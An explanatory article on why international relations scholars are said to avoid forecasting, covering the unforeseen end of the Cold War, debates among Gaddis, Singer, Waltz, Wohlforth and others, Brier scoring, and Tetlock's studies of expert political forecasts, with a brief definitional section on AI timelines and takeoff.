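# Forecasting aversion in international relations: from the end of the Cold War to AI timelines

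## What counts as a prediction in international relations and how forecasts are scored

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and other actors across borders, including war, alliances, trade and diplomacy. Most universities house it in their political science departments. According to the Center for Political Studies (2018), Paul Avey and Michael Desch reported in 2014 that the current and former American policymakers they surveyed regularly followed academic research on national security, though the policymakers' answers cast doubt on how useful they found the most scientific kinds. Research that informs policy involves expectations about the future, since anyone who recommends sanctions must expect them to achieve something. Yet IR scholars have a reputation for distrusting statements about the future.

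Forecasting aversion is a reluctance to make, publish or credit claims about specific future events, whatever the evidence for them. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, described colleagues who eagerly call their work useful for understanding the future but show a "deep reluctance" to evaluate theories by scoring their predictions. Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2015), in *Prediksjon i internasjonal politikk*, wrote that the general view in the discipline is that its theories can explain but cannot predict, and argued that this view is mistaken. Both men work on forecasting armed conflict and want more such work, so they have an interest in the matter, and their descriptions don't measure how common the aversion is.

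Scholars of international relations (IR) are often said to avoid forecasting because of two embarrassments. They did not foresee the end of the Cold War, a failure that the historian John Lewis Gaddis held against much of IR theory, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found that political experts forecast badly. On this account, reviewers for IR journals also learned to reject claims about the future. The part about reviewers has the least direct evidence, partly because of how journals work.

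A journal's editor can reject a submitted article at once or send it to peer reviewers, usually two or three anonymous scholars in the same field, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection before the editor decides. Reviewers' reports are normally confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what a journal rejected or why. A shortage of published forecasts could therefore arise because reviewers or editors reject them, or because scholars do not write them. In *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, Andrew Miller (2024) allows that scholars may expect to lose more credibility from a wrong prediction than they would gain from a right one. That expectation alone would keep forecasts out of journals, even if reviewers were not hostile to them.

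### Realism and the events of 1989–91

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States, which led NATO, and the Soviet Union, which led the Warsaw Pact. Realism, long the dominant school of IR theory, explains war and peace chiefly by the distribution of military power among states that have no authority above them, and much less by those states' domestic politics. John Mearsheimer (1990) set out the reasoning for general readers in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, an essay for the *Atlantic Monthly*. In a bipolar system, such as Cold War Europe, two powers outclass all the others. A multipolar system, such as Europe in 1914, has several great powers. Two great powers make one pair that might go to war, while five make ten pairs and can also gang up on one another or misjudge who will side with whom. A realist of this kind therefore had reason to think the Cold War order stable,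 and would have watched armies and arsenals, with much less reason to watch a Polish trade union or the convictions of a new Soviet leader.

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He abandoned the policy of using force where necessary to keep Communist governments in power in Eastern Europe, according to the US State Department's historians in *Fall of Communism in Eastern Europe, 1989*. In 1989 Poland held its first competitive elections since before the Second World War, and Solidarity, a trade union that the Communists had banned in 1981, formed a government. On 9 November 1989 East Germany lifted its restrictions on travel to West Berlin, and that night crowds began to tear down the Berlin Wall. The Communists of Czechoslovakia then gave up power peacefully, and in December an armed uprising overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania. Gorbachev and President George H. W.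 Bush hailed the end of the Cold War at a summit off Malta on 2–3 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Final Curtain*. The Soviet Communist Party gave up its monopoly of power on 7 February 1990, and Germany reunified that October. On 19 August 1991 eight Soviet hard-liners declared that they had seized power. Their coup collapsed two days later, having humiliated Gorbachev and made a hero of the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, according to the National Security Archive (2021). On 8 December Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and *The Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2021) dates the formal dissolution to the next day.

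Many Western commentators had expected the division of Europe to last for years, according to *The Collapse of Communism in the East Bloc*, in the textbook *A History of Western Society*. Even in August 1990, after the Wall had fallen, Mearsheimer thought it "probably most likely" that Germany and the Soviet Union would emerge as powers of roughly equal strength. The Soviet Union dissolved sixteen months later. He had mentioned that national movements might pull it apart, but he had not put a probability on it.

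### Five meanings of "prediction"

Scholars use the word "prediction" in at least five senses, and whether this was a failure of prediction depends on which one is meant. Mearsheimer published a longer, scholarly version of the same argument that summer in the journal *International Security*. Together, the two articles contain an example of each sense, all about the chance of war in Europe after the Cold War.

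A forecast is a statement, made before the outcome is known, about what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. In the *Atlantic*, Mearsheimer wrote that the next forty-five years in Europe, a period ending in 2035, were likely to be substantially more violent than the past forty-five, though less violent than the forty-five before those. He compared the earlier periods by their death tolls, writing that wars had killed some 50 million Europeans between 1900 and 1945 and only about 15,000 since. Russia's war against Ukraine has killed far more than 15,000 people, so on a count of deaths the forecast has already come true. It still cannot be scored numerically, because Mearsheimer wrote "likely" instead of giving a probability. The death count also does not establish his theory's main claim, that multipolarity would cause the violence.

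The journal version, *Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer, 1990), is more guarded. It claims that the risk of war would rise markedly if Soviet forces left Eastern Europe, American and British forces left the Continent, and both alliances ceased to function. This is a conditional claim, which states what would follow from an event without saying how likely the event is. Mearsheimer added in a footnote that a complete end to the Cold War was not inevitable and that a halfway outcome was also quite likely. NATO survived and American troops stayed, so the condition was never fully met, and a defender can say that the claim is untested. One pair of articles cannot show whether peer review explains the difference between the two versions. Mearsheimer also argued in the journal version that social scientists should offer predictions about momentous events, because predictions clarify disagreements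 and put theories to their best test.

Policy advice consists mostly of conditional claims. As Gleditsch puts it, a claim that a policy will have certain consequences is a prediction, whether or not the adviser thinks of it as one. If nobody follows the advice, the prediction goes untested because its condition is never met, as happened with Mearsheimer's journal claim.

Both versions rest on a general prediction, which is a claim that a pattern will hold across many cases. Here the claim is that war is more likely in multipolar systems than in bipolar ones. Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, call such generalizations "nomoscopic" and distinguish them from "idioscopic" predictions, which concern a concrete future situation. One war or one long peace cannot refute a general prediction, because testing it requires many cases, and these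 were missing here. Mearsheimer, who argued chiefly by deduction, conceded that no empirical study conclusively supported the claim, since the European system had been multipolar from its beginnings until 1945 and so offered no earlier bipolar period for comparison.

He also wrote scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future might unfold, with or without a probability. In one, Europe was free of nuclear weapons. In another, Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept theirs and nobody else acquired any. He doubted the second scenario because he thought Germany would "prevent it over the long run". More than three decades later, Germany still has no nuclear weapons of its own, but the claim cannot be scored as failed because it sets no deadline.

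Mearsheimer was even less precise in the same essay when he called civil war in Yugoslavia "a distinct possibility". Fighting broke out there within a year, which a generous reader might count as a correct forecast, but he also raised possible trouble between Hungary and Romania, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, and none of these pairs went to war. Gleditsch objects to such language because a reader who is told that an event is possible learns little except that its probability is not exactly zero or one.

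Finally, scholars often say that a theory "predicts" past events when it fits them. Mearsheimer, for example, uses his theory to explain the peace of 1945–90 by bipolarity, the rough military equality of the two superpowers and their nuclear arsenals, and the earlier wars largely by multipolarity. Keith Dowding uses "prediction" in this sense in *Why Forecast?*, where he defines a scientific prediction as a logical implication of a theory, which need not refer to the future. But the theorist already knew what had happened. Robert Northcott, in *Prediction, history and political science*, points out that many pundits can plausibly explain five election results afterwards, while few can predict all five. Researchers can hold back some past cases and test a theory on those, but Andrew Miller replies that it is hard to verify that the held-back cases had no influence on the theory. Northcott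 says researchers can also choose between rival explanations by looking for more evidence about the particular case, as historians do.

Dowding thinks a theory of international politics can be good even if it yields no forecasts. He compares the field to astronomy, which nobody thinks less of because astronomers can forecast an eclipse but not a meteorite landing on the White House lawn. In *On prediction in political science* (2019), he and Charles Miller also argued that accurate forecasts will not always help anyone understand how to change an outcome. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that it is unfair to fault IR theories for not producing falsifiable forecasts, because other things are almost never equal in world politics, but reasonable to ask about the track records of theorists who enter high-stakes policy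 debates.

Gleditsch answers the sceptics by asking why anyone should be so confident that a theory is correct if it gives no good guide to future events. The astronomy comparison seems a fair defence of someone who only wants to explain the past. It is a much weaker defence of a scholar who tells a government what to do, because that scholar has already made a claim about the future, however difficult the subject is.

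### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can be scored only if someone can check its claim. Andrew Miller says a theory-based prediction needs at least a time frame, measurable outcomes and causes, and a statement of which cases the theory covers. Gleditsch recounts a bet that shows how even careful people get this wrong. In 2008, Bryan Caplan and Raphael Frank bet on whether terrorism and riots would kill more than 500 people in France over the next ten years. In 2018 they could not agree on who had won. Caplan counted 256 deaths from terrorism and apparently none from rioting. Frank counted more than 500 deaths, but he included the victims of a plane that its co-pilot had deliberately crashed in France and many people whom the French police had killed.

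Where the outcome is clear and the forecaster has given probabilities, there are two standard things to measure. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: for a well-calibrated forecaster, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

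where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and six occur. Each event that occurs adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$, and each that does not adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. The total is $6 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.64 = 2.8$, and dividing by ten gives 0.28. Two lazier forecasters, who repeat the same number every time, would have done better on the same events:

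| Probability given to every event | Added by each event that occurs | Added by each that does not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a fraction $f$ of the events occur and the forecaster gives each one a probability of $q$, the average score is $(q-f)^2 + f(1-f)$. The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is zero only when $q = f$. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and equals 0.24 when 60% of the events occur. Forecasting 80% in that case adds 0.04 to the score.

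The forecaster who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated on these ten events but does not distinguish those that will happen from those that will not. Someone who gave 90% to the six that occurred and 10% to the four that did not would score 0.01.

Scores from different studies are not always directly comparable. Some researchers add the squared errors for both possibilities, that the event happens and that it does not. This doubles every score, so 0.28 becomes 0.56, and always answering 50% scores 0.50. Scores also depend on the questions. If 2% of countries have a coup in a given year, a forecaster who says 2% for every country scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about individual countries. Forecasters can therefore be compared fairly only on the same questions.

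The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. A scholar who in 1985 gave the Soviet Union a 5% chance of dissolving by the end of 1991 would have scored 0.90, which is very poor, but events with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty. Telling bad judgement from bad luck would take many more forecasts from the same scholar, and most scholars of the 1980s left no such record.

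### AI timelines and takeoff

The same vocabulary applies to claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, but definitions differ, so two people who name the same year for AGI may be forecasting different things. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It can be scored like any other forecast if it gives a checkable level, a date and a probability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people also use the word for the speed of that passage. The basic argument for a fast takeoff is the conditional claim that if AI becomes able to improve AI research, AI progress could speed itself up. If the first advance takes a year and each advance doubles the speed of research, the next advance of the same size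 takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole series takes no more than two years. But if each advance also takes twice as much work as the last, the two effects cancel and every advance still takes a year. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which of these cases is closer to the truth, and over how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow down even very fast researchers.

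## What scholars concluded from the failure to foresee 1989–91

### Gaddis's charge

In the winter of 1992/93 John Lewis Gaddis published *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* in *International Security*, which had published the longer of Mearsheimer's two articles. Much of the later argument about the failure is a reply to Gaddis's article.

Gaddis held IR theorists to a standard he thought they had accepted. He cited Hans Morgenthau, who did more than anyone to establish realism in American universities after 1945, and the physicist Stephen Hawking for the view that a good theory must make claims about things nobody has yet observed. Many American scholars had modelled their work on the natural sciences since the 1950s. Gaddis asked whether any of this work had forecast the largest change in world politics since the Second World War.

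Gaddis sorted the work into three approaches. Behavioural researchers measure what states do across many cases and look for regularities. Structural theorists, such as Mearsheimer, reason from the distribution of power in the international system. Evolutionary theorists look for long trends or cycles in history. Gaddis found that none of the three had forecast how the Cold War would end. The general reason, as Nicholas Kitchen (2010) summarises it in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, was that theorists kept a deterministic idea of social science even while natural scientists were coming to accept unpredictability. Gaddis also complained in a 1992 newspaper article that the second most powerful state on earth had voluntarily given up power, although theorists had insisted that this could never happen. He concluded that the scientific approach forecast no better than the old-fashioned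 methods it was meant to replace.

That verdict favors neither approach, since the old-fashioned methods had not done well either. Anders Stephanson notes in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis's own book *The Long Peace* celebrated the stability of the Cold War just as the conflict was ending. Gaddis was open to some kinds of prediction. In 1995 he discussed a computer simulation of the Cold War with the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose model showed how a seemingly robust system can suddenly break down when one side moves to the other's point of view. Gaddis called this an important advance on earlier predictive modelling. He seems to have objected to theories that left no room for sudden change, rather than to forecasting in general.

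### Whose failure it was

Gaddis had treated J. David Singer, who spent decades assembling data on wars, as the main representative of the behavioural approach. Singer's reply, *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, distinguished the demise of the Soviet state from the end of its armed rivalry with the United States. People tend to conflate these two outcomes, which were linked by a dramatic shift in Soviet foreign policy. The distinction matters for assigning blame, because experts on Soviet agriculture and industry had the best chance of foreseeing the state's demise, while the end of a great-power rivalry is a subject for IR scholars.

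Singer thought almost everyone had missed both. He ranked the performance of intelligence analysts, who had the money and the assignment, as the worst. Journalists, military strategists and historians did little better. The historian Paul Kennedy, for example, predicted in 1987 that the Soviet empire would continue as a heavily armed superpower. Few of Singer's own colleagues were working on the Soviet Union at all. They were looking for regularities that held across many states and a century or more of history. Singer suspected that a count of articles in the more rigorous journals would confirm this, but he didn't carry out the count. If he was right, behavioural researchers had not tried to forecast the end of the Cold War, and for a field that studies war and peace, that is perhaps no better than trying and failing.

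Michael Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, blames the Western study of the Soviet system rather than IR. Specialists had elaborate and conflicting theories of the Soviet Union as the living alternative to market capitalism, and nearly all of these led them to expect that the system would endure, whatever its problems. Cox concludes that few analysts could have predicted what happened. This explains the surprise at the Soviet collapse well, but it explains less well why the peaceful end of the rivalry was a surprise, because a Soviet Union that survived could also have made peace with the West, and did so for a year or two before it collapsed.

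Ted Hopf answered Gaddis in 1993 with a critique that Kitchen considers more fundamental. Hopf argued that the sociology of the discipline, more than its theories, was at fault because it kept scholars from asking the right questions. Singer's recollections offer some support for this. In 1985, four years before the Berlin Wall fell, an academy with ties to Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church held a conference in Geneva on Russia after the Soviet Union. Singer and several others declined their invitations because of the sponsor and the involvement of ardent cold warriors. He later read the four conference volumes, judged the conference a serious enterprise and wrote that he owed the organisers an apology.

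Singer also wrote that doctoral programmes, research grants and the mainstream journals all rewarded conformity with the official American picture of a monolithic, expanding enemy. This is one man's angry recollection, and it describes resistance to particular forecasts rather than forecasting aversion. A reviewer who resists the idea of a Soviet retreat but is comfortable with a permanent Soviet threat is objecting to what the forecast says.

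### What realism can and cannot be charged with

John Vasquez, in *The Power of Power Politics*, thought Gaddis was wrong to blame methods for the failure, because predictions come from theories. He instead blamed realism, the theory that most of the surprised experts shared. Realists expect states to struggle for power and see danger in appeasement, so they were inclined to suspect a trick when Gorbachev began to make unilateral concessions. Vasquez conceded that realism's rivals did not forecast the end of the Cold War either. He claimed only that they were quicker to recognise what Gorbachev was doing, because psychologists and peace researchers had been recommending such concessions to the United States for decades.

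Some theorists first replied that failing to explain a single data point does little damage to a theory. Vasquez, who grants this defence some logical merit, attributes it to Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, and Robert Keohane, a prominent critic of realism. But how much a single event should count depends on the probability each theory assigned to it beforehand. If one theory had assigned a 2% chance to a peaceful Soviet retreat and its rival 20%, the retreat should raise the odds in favour of the rival tenfold, which is a lot for one data point. Nobody can do this calculation for the real theories, because their supporters never published such probabilities.

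In work published before 1985, realists mostly expected a declining Soviet Union to become more aggressive. The strategist Edward Luttwak predicted in 1982 that economic pressure at home would make Moscow more dangerous to its neighbours, especially in Asia. Waltz wrote in 1981 that Soviet weakness made a military build-up and expansion understandable. In 1990, with the Soviet Union in retreat, he wrote that its behaviour had changed as its capabilities waned. Vasquez's most serious point is that if weakness explains both expansion in 1981 and retreat in 1990, someone who knew that the Soviet Union was weakening could not have used the theory to tell which would follow.

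William Wohlforth, who has defended realism at greatest length on this question, acknowledged a "predictive failure of realist theories" in a 1994/95 article. He attributed the failure to the difficulty of assessing power, and agreed that power as political scientists usually measure it had little to do with events after 1987. But he argued that Soviet leaders acted on their perception of decline, and that rival theories were no more determinate than realism and explained less. Vasquez objects that this version of realism appeared only after the fact. He also doubts that it fits the period, because the two superpowers took steps to reduce the danger of war after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet power was rising.

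Four years later, in *Reality Check*, Wohlforth (1998) found the discipline divided among scholars who thought the failure undermined its whole research agenda, those who wanted to shift the balance among its theories, and those who saw little relevance to theory. He wrote that new documents from the Soviet side had not settled the matter because people rarely spelled out what evidence their arguments implied. By 2011, in *No one loves a realist explanation*, he had concluded that realist explanations had held up over time and against new evidence, although most writers on the subject dismissed them. He could be right, since Soviet decline may well have been a main cause of the retreat even if no realist predicted that it would be. But a good explanation found afterwards is not a forecast, and a government that consulted realists in 1985 would have heard warnings of aggression.

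### Predictions with conditions attached

In the boldest reply to Gaddis, *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996), James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett denied that the failure was complete. They used "prophecy" for a flat assertion that something will happen, such as that a third world war will break out at a stated hour on a stated day, and "scientific prediction" for a conditional claim. They thought that IR had produced a good scientific prediction about the Cold War.

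Research on the democratic peace has found that democracies seldom or never fight wars against one another. If that is so, tensions between a democracy and an autocracy should ease when the autocracy becomes more democratic. Russett and Harvey Starr applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union in a 1981 textbook. In the same passage, they warned that liberalisation could revive separatist movements among the Soviet nationalities and break up "the world's last great colonial empire". Ten years later both things had happened. In Polity III, a dataset that scores states' democratic institutions from 0 to 10, the Soviet Union's score rose from 0 in 1986 to 5 in 1989 and 7 in 1991.

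In 1998 Wohlforth knew of no other claim to predictive success by theorists of international relations. Russett's success is real but limited, because he did not say how likely Soviet liberalisation was, and liberalisation was the surprising part. A planner who accepted every word of the passage in 1981 could still have believed that the Cold War would last another fifty years. The timing also fits his argument poorly, since much of the thaw came before most of the democracy. The superpowers signed their treaty to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles in December 1987, yet in 1988 the organisation Freedom House still rated the Soviet Union 6 for political rights and 5 for civil liberties, on scales from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

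Ray and Russett dismissed Wohlforth's realist account as an explanation after the fact while calling their own a conditional prediction, and one of the journal's anonymous reviewers asked what the difference was. Ray and Russett printed the question in a footnote. They replied that realism had led people to expect a violent end to the Cold War, that the shift in power Wohlforth relied on had arguably come only after the Cold War was over, and that Russett had written before the events, whereas Wohlforth had not. Reviewers' responses to claims of successful prediction are rarely published. This reviewer was sceptical but the article still appeared, though a single case is very weak evidence about reviewers in general.

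Singer agreed that contingent predictions are the useful kind, since governments want to know what will happen if they take a given action. His example was George Kennan, the American diplomat who argued in 1947 that patient containment would lead to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". More than forty years later, the Soviet Union mellowed and then broke up. Because Kennan had set no date, a critic writing in 1980 could not have shown that he was wrong.

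### The older view that theories explain and need not forecast

Gaddis's charge applied less to scholars who had never promised forecasts. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the most influential book in the field, aims to explain why wars recur, without predicting when any particular war will start. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson observes in *Analyticism* that the book deliberately uses few terms to describe the structure of the international system. In most of the debate that followed, other scholars tried to add to the theory so that it would yield testable predictions about particular states.

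Waltz resisted such attempts because he thought a theory of this kind describes only the pressures on states. With no world government to protect them, states are under pressure to look after themselves and to balance against the powerful. How a given state responds depends on its own government and politics, which the theory leaves out. *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) compares this distinction to one in economics. An economist can explain how competition pushes firms to cut costs without claiming to know what a particular firm will do next year. For Waltz, the ultimate test of a theory was explanation rather than prediction.

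This position is coherent and would excuse Waltz from forecasting Gorbachev, but he did not keep to it strictly. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that realist theory is a better guide to what will happen than to when, and that other states will one day restore the balance that the Soviet collapse upset. That is a prediction, and because it has no date, nothing can count against it.

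Waltz had given scholars a principled reason not to forecast ten years before 1989, in the discipline's best-known book, so the end of the Cold War cannot be the only source of their wariness. It may have made his position more attractive. It may also have done the opposite, since Gaddis, Singer, Ray and Russett all responded to the failure to foresee it by writing about how scholars might predict better or what kind of prediction to attempt. The scholars who took part in the argument over 1989 did not generally give up on prediction.

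*God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), by Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber, argued that international relations had taken the wrong science as its model and should give up the kind of forecasting physicists do. Physicists can isolate a few forces and repeat an experiment, but in world politics many causes interact, accidents change the path of events, and people learn from one crisis and behave differently in the next. The paper preferred a comparison with evolutionary biology. Biologists can explain how a species came about, and they understand the mechanisms of selection very well, but they do not predict which species will exist in a million years.

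*Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), a later version of the argument, argued that five decades of well-funded work in imitation of physics had produced few results that anyone could hold with high confidence. Even the strongest generalisations, such as that neighbours are more likely to fight each other than distant states are, were in its view close to trivial and had important exceptions.

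They proposed that scholars replace point predictions with scenarios and track these as events unfold. The analyst first separates what seems nearly certain about a problem, such as the age structure of a population, from what is both important and uncertain, such as who will win a succession struggle. Different answers to the uncertain questions produce a few distinct stories about the future. For each story, the analyst lists early signs that would suggest events were heading that way, then watches for them and revises. Stein and several colleagues had tried something similar in 1998, with five scenarios for Israeli-Palestinian relations in 2002.

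The method would clearly have been useful in 1985. An analyst could have written a scenario in which a Soviet reformer gave up Eastern Europe, and listed withdrawal from Afghanistan or tolerance of a non-Communist government in Warsaw among its early signs. Seeing those signs would have been a reason to take the scenario more seriously, which means judging it more probable. Unless analysts put a number on that probability, or at least rank their scenarios, they can see the same signs and disagree about what they have learned, and nobody can check later whose scenarios were any good. The four scholars gave sound reasons not to expect laws of world politics that work like Newton's, but those reasons do not rule out giving one scenario a 10% chance and another 40%.

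### Those who came close

Several people did predict the end of the Soviet Union, or something near it. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* He thought the regime had cut itself off from its own society and the outside world, and would collapse between 1980 and 1985 during a war with China. In 1984 KGB officers laughed about the prediction with the imprisoned dissident Natan Sharansky, pointing out that Amalrik was dead and they were still there. The Soviet Union collapsed six years after the last date Amalrik gave, without the war he had predicted.

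In 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins presented a paper on the future decline of the Russian empire, and he published the argument in a book in 1986. He argued on geopolitical grounds that an empire with richer enemies on several sides, and commitments larger than it can pay for, eventually breaks up. His account is closer than Amalrik's to what many historians now say about Soviet decline. But Collins also predicted an all-out war between the two rival empires, and did not foresee that the collapse would be peaceful, which was what astonished people most.

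John Mueller, a political scientist, came closest to capturing the tone of events. In a conference paper of March 1986, a year after Gorbachev took office, he wrote that the Soviet Union had considerable incentives to reduce its commitment to world revolution and that this "could eventually result in the end of the cold war". Ray and Russett admire the paper but credit it more to wisdom and a practical weighing of costs and benefits than to any theory. The phrase "could eventually" weakens the forecast, because no outcome could have proved it wrong. Singer also published an article in 1986, in which the rivalry winds down abruptly in 1988. In his scenario, the United States fires a nuclear missile at an East German city, the Soviets denounce the attack instead of retaliating, and American voters throw out the administration.

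Wohlforth tests such cases by asking whether the author predicted the outcome as the result of a particular causal process and whether that process then occurred. Amalrik, Collins and Singer all fail this test. It is fair for theories but too strict for forecasts, since a government that prepared for a Soviet collapse in the 1980s would have benefited from the warning even though the war with China never came.

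A better reason for caution about forecasts is that so many people had predicted the end of the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill predicted it repeatedly from 1920 onwards, and the French writer Michel Garder set the date at 1970. Reviewing Garder's book, the Yale political scientist Frederick Barghoorn called it the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions, and added that successful political systems are tenacious. Barghoorn was right about Garder's date, and his review is good evidence that people were wary of such forecasts long before 1989. With enough predictions spread over seventy years, some were bound to come close to 1991. Finding out whether Amalrik or Collins knew something that Garder did not would require other forecasts by each of them, made in the same way.

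### Why revolutions surprise even the people who make them

The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation for why theorists, spies and dissidents alike were surprised. In *Now out of Never* (1991) he argued that people under a repressive government conceal what they think of it. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join. The threshold depends on how much the person dislikes the regime and fears punishment, and no outsider can observe it.

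A society of ten people shows how this works. Suppose that their thresholds, in per cent, are

$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100.$$

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That is 10% of the population, too few for anyone else to join, so the country looks calm. Now suppose a bad day at work lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. That person joins, which raises the share protesting to 20%, enough for the third person to join. That makes 30%, enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten people are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays home.

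If the third person's threshold in the original list were 30 instead of 20, the same bad day would have almost no effect. The second person would join the first, but the third would stay at home, and the protest would stop at 20%. Before the bad day, the two countries would have looked identical to a visitor, with one protester each. Opinion polls would not have helped much, since people who lie to their neighbours will also lie to a pollster. After a revolution, everyone says they had hated the regime for years, and the revolution looks inevitable.

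Kuran's argument helps explain the crowds in Leipzig and Prague, but not why Gorbachev decided against using force. That decision lowered thresholds across Eastern Europe by making protest safer. If Kuran is right, nobody could have named the month in which East Germany would collapse. But an analyst could still have noticed that the regimes rested on fear, that the fear depended on Soviet troops, and that such regimes can therefore fall very quickly once people doubt that the troops will intervene. Those were reasons to raise the estimated probability of a collapse from, say, 1% a year to 5%, even though the regimes would still most likely survive any given year.

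### Two lessons that pull apart

Scholars could conclude from the failure to foresee 1989–91 that they should distrust forecasts and say less about the future, since the best-informed observers had missed the most important event of their careers. They could instead conclude that they should distrust the assumption that the present order will last, and say more about the future, particularly about unlikely upheavals.

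The failure supports the second lesson better, because experts in 1989 were wrong mainly in expecting continuity. Few had published a forecast that the Soviet Union would survive the century, but they had assumed it would and planned on it. In March 1986 a Senate committee asked Robert Gates, then the head of the CIA's analysts, what they were doing to prepare for change in the Soviet Union. He replied that without any hint of fundamental change he could not spare the resources to speculate, a decision that itself relied on an implicit forecast of continuity.

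The first lesson has evidence behind it. Every forecast that dated the Soviet collapse before 1991 was wrong, so readers were right to distrust them. Expecting no change is an excellent rule over short periods. Suppose, for illustration, that the Cold War order had a 2% chance of breaking down each year. Someone who predicted every January that it would last until December would have been right 98% of the time. But the chance of its lasting forty-five years was only $0.98^{45} \approx 0.40$, so it was more likely than not to break down within that period. The experts of the 1980s could have been right almost every year and still have been badly wrong about the world in which their students would work.

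A single collapse cannot show how likely an order was to collapse in any given year, or how much that likelihood varies between orders. People study 1989 because the order fell, and write much less about orders that outlasted predictions of their end. *History ends, worlds collide* accepts that it is usually wise not to generalise from a few unusual events, but calls such modesty misplaced here because the Cold War was also a conflict about how to organise political, economic and social life. That is a good reason to think the collapse was important, but it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

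A more radical version of the first lesson holds that numbers of this kind are an illusion. *Of Gardens, Forests, and Parks* (Peter Katzenstein, 2022) argues that scholars of world politics, following economists, treat the future as a matter of calculable risk and fail to recognise real uncertainty, in which people do not know what they have left out of their models. Some events probably are like that, but the Soviet collapse does not look like one of them, because people had thought of it. In 1969 Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, edited a book on the Soviet future in which six of the fourteen contributions treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. In another book, published in 1989 shortly before the Berlin Wall fell, he listed collapse among five possible futures but considered it much more remote than renewed stagnation.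 He also gave a probability with a date, which was very unusual at the time, putting the chance that some form of communism would still exist in the Soviet Union in 2017 at a little over 50%. That forecast has a Brier score of about 0.26, compared with 1 for a forecast that communism was certain to last.

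## How well political experts' forecasts have matched events

### Tetlock's twenty years of scored forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in expert forecasts while watching political advisers cope with Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse. According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both camps explained away their mistakes, and neither seemed to learn much. Tetlock set out to collect forecasts that he could score.

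Tetlock ran a series of fairly small forecasting exercises between 1984 and 2003 and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. His *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* gives totals of 284 experts and 28,000 predictions. A blog post by ayjay (2010) gives the same number of experts but 82,361 predictions. The two counts are probably compatible, because a standard question had three possible answers, each with its own probability, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

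The experts were officials, professors, journalists, economists and intelligence analysts, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. According to Collins's detailed book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. Only some of them studied international relations. The results therefore describe political experts in general, and applying them to IR scholars requires assuming that IR scholars are much like the rest.

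Each expert divided ten points among three possible futures. These might be a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, or economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

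### What the chimpanzee line leaves out

The average expert in the book did slightly better than chance, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Yet the book is best known for supposedly showing that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

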